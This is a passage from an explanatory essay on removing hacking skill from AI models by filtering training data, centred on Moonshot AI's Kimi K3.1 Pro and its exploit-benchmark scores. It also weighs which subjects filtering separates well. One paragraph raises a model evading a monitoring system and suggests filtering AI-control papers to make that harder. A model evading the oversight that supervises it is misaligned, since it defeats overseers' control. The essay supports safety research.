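The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published the kind of comparison that these other cases lack. In October 2026, it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot had noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It traced the improvement to security material scattered through the general data used in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and to a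 set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning.

Moonshot removed the material from both stages and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then compared the released model with a version trained with the material left in. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. For each flaw, a model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to exploit the flaw to run arbitrary code. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores in the table. The last column shows how many tasks each score would represent if the test had 21.

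| Model | Tasks solved | Out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | 7 |
| K3.1 Pro with the security material | 90.5% | 19 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 18 |

All four percentages are consistent with a test of 21 tasks. If every task counts equally, the only test sizes below 200 that could produce all four are multiples of 21. With 21 tasks, removing the security material would have lowered the model's score by only two tasks. If the released model failed two tasks that the other version solved, and solved none that the other version failed, chance alone would produce a result like this a quarter of the time. With 210 tasks, the difference would be 20 tasks, which would be much harder to attribute to chance.

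The improvement over K3 is much larger, at 10 of 21 tasks, even though the released model was trained without the security material. At least three explanations are possible.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more training after pretraining. The base model had therefore already been trained on whatever security material was in K3's data, and filtering the later stages couldn't undo that. Some security material probably also got past the filter, because it is mixed in with ordinary programming. For instance, a note about a software update often describes the flaw that the update fixes.

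**Transfer from general coding skill.** To exploit a flaw, a model has to read a large program, form a theory of how it behaves, test the theory and try again. K3.1 Pro practised similar work in its other training. Moonshot AI describes a long project in which the model taught a simulated human body to walk. When adjusting the rewards didn't improve the arm movements, the model ran experiments on the simulator to find out why. A hacker could use the same habit. But the score on the company's own test of long coding projects rose only from 55.95% for K3 to 61.2% for K3.1 Pro. The two tests have different scales, so general skill could still explain the much larger jump in hacking, but that isn't obvious from the coding scores alone.

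K3 shows that being good at programming doesn't automatically make a model good at hacking. Fortune (2026) reports that it consistently ranked among the top three models on the benchmarks Moonshot published. But when the British and American governments' AI testing bodies ran a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency. K3 also failed all 41 tasks that involved taking full control through flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. TechInformed reports that the strongest models in that comparison solved 20 on average.

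The Decoder suggests that K3 may have lacked training data on hacking. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the output of Anthropic's models. If this unproven accusation is true, Anthropic's classifiers would have accidentally filtered most advanced hacking out of that output. K3 would then show that a lack of training data on hacking can limit a model's hacking ability even when it programs well, and K3.1 Pro would suggest that more training in other subjects can make up for much of the loss.

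The removal may have had a larger effect than the scores show. If most of the tasks are easy for the unfiltered model, it could lose a good deal of skill and still solve them, especially with three attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a model that succeeded on 54% of attempts would solve 90.5% of the tasks within three, and one that succeeded on about 43% would solve 81%. K3 would succeed on about 13% of attempts. The removal would then have undone more than a quarter of the improvement over K3, compared with about a sixth when measured by the raw scores. Harder tasks might have separated the two versions further.

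The UK's AI Security Institute later tested the released model on harder tasks. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed similarly on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, although neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 in June because of its hacking ability. Even after the removal, then, the open-weight model had about the level of hacking skill that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

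Moonshot's aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It had not promised to remove the skill. Maier notes that the company told readers K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By that standard, the release may have succeeded. The removal also kept K3.1 Pro slightly below DeepSeek's open model on Moonshot's test, instead of slightly above it.

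None of these results shows whether removing the security material made the model worse at programming. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The released model is clearly a strong programmer, but there is no score for the version with the security material, which might have done better or no differently. Comparing the two versions on both programming and hacking would be more informative than a hacking score alone. It would also help to know the effect of removing security material before pretraining, which could be much larger for both subjects.

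### Which subjects are easiest to separate

The cases so far suggest that the drawbacks of removing a subject depend on how much of it a model could learn or work out from material the developer wants to keep, and on how many users want help with the subject itself.

Rare facts are the easiest to remove, because few documents state them and nothing else implies them. Wei thought filtering might suit some of this material, such as papers on AI control, which studies how to supervise models that may not be trustworthy. Few users would miss the details of a particular monitoring system, and a model that didn't know them would have a harder time evading that system.

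Virology contains many facts like this, which is probably why *Deep Ignorance* could remove so much of it from a small model with little harm to the model's other abilities. But virology also involves design and analysis, which draw on all of biology, and a small model has little of this skill. As models improve, more of their ability in virology may come from general biology, so a filter would have to remove more general biology to have the same effect. This would reconcile O'Brien's results with Wei's, though nobody has tested it directly.

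Medicine overlaps even more with biology, yet Rathi and Radford removed most medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters with only a slight loss in biology. Medicine's distinctive vocabulary helped, since their filter could pick out single words. If the same method worked on a commercial model, losing medicine itself would matter more than the loss in biology, because so many people ask chatbots about their health. A filter aimed at virology would also remove some medical knowledge, since questions such as why a vaccine needs a second dose involve both subjects.

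Hacking is probably the hardest of these to separate. An attacker and a defender look for the same flaws in the same code and differ mainly in what they do next. O'Brien's division of users would also help less here. A biologist could easily register for a specialist model, and most other people would never need it. But anyone who writes software for the public has to check it for security flaws, and programmers are among the heaviest users of these models.
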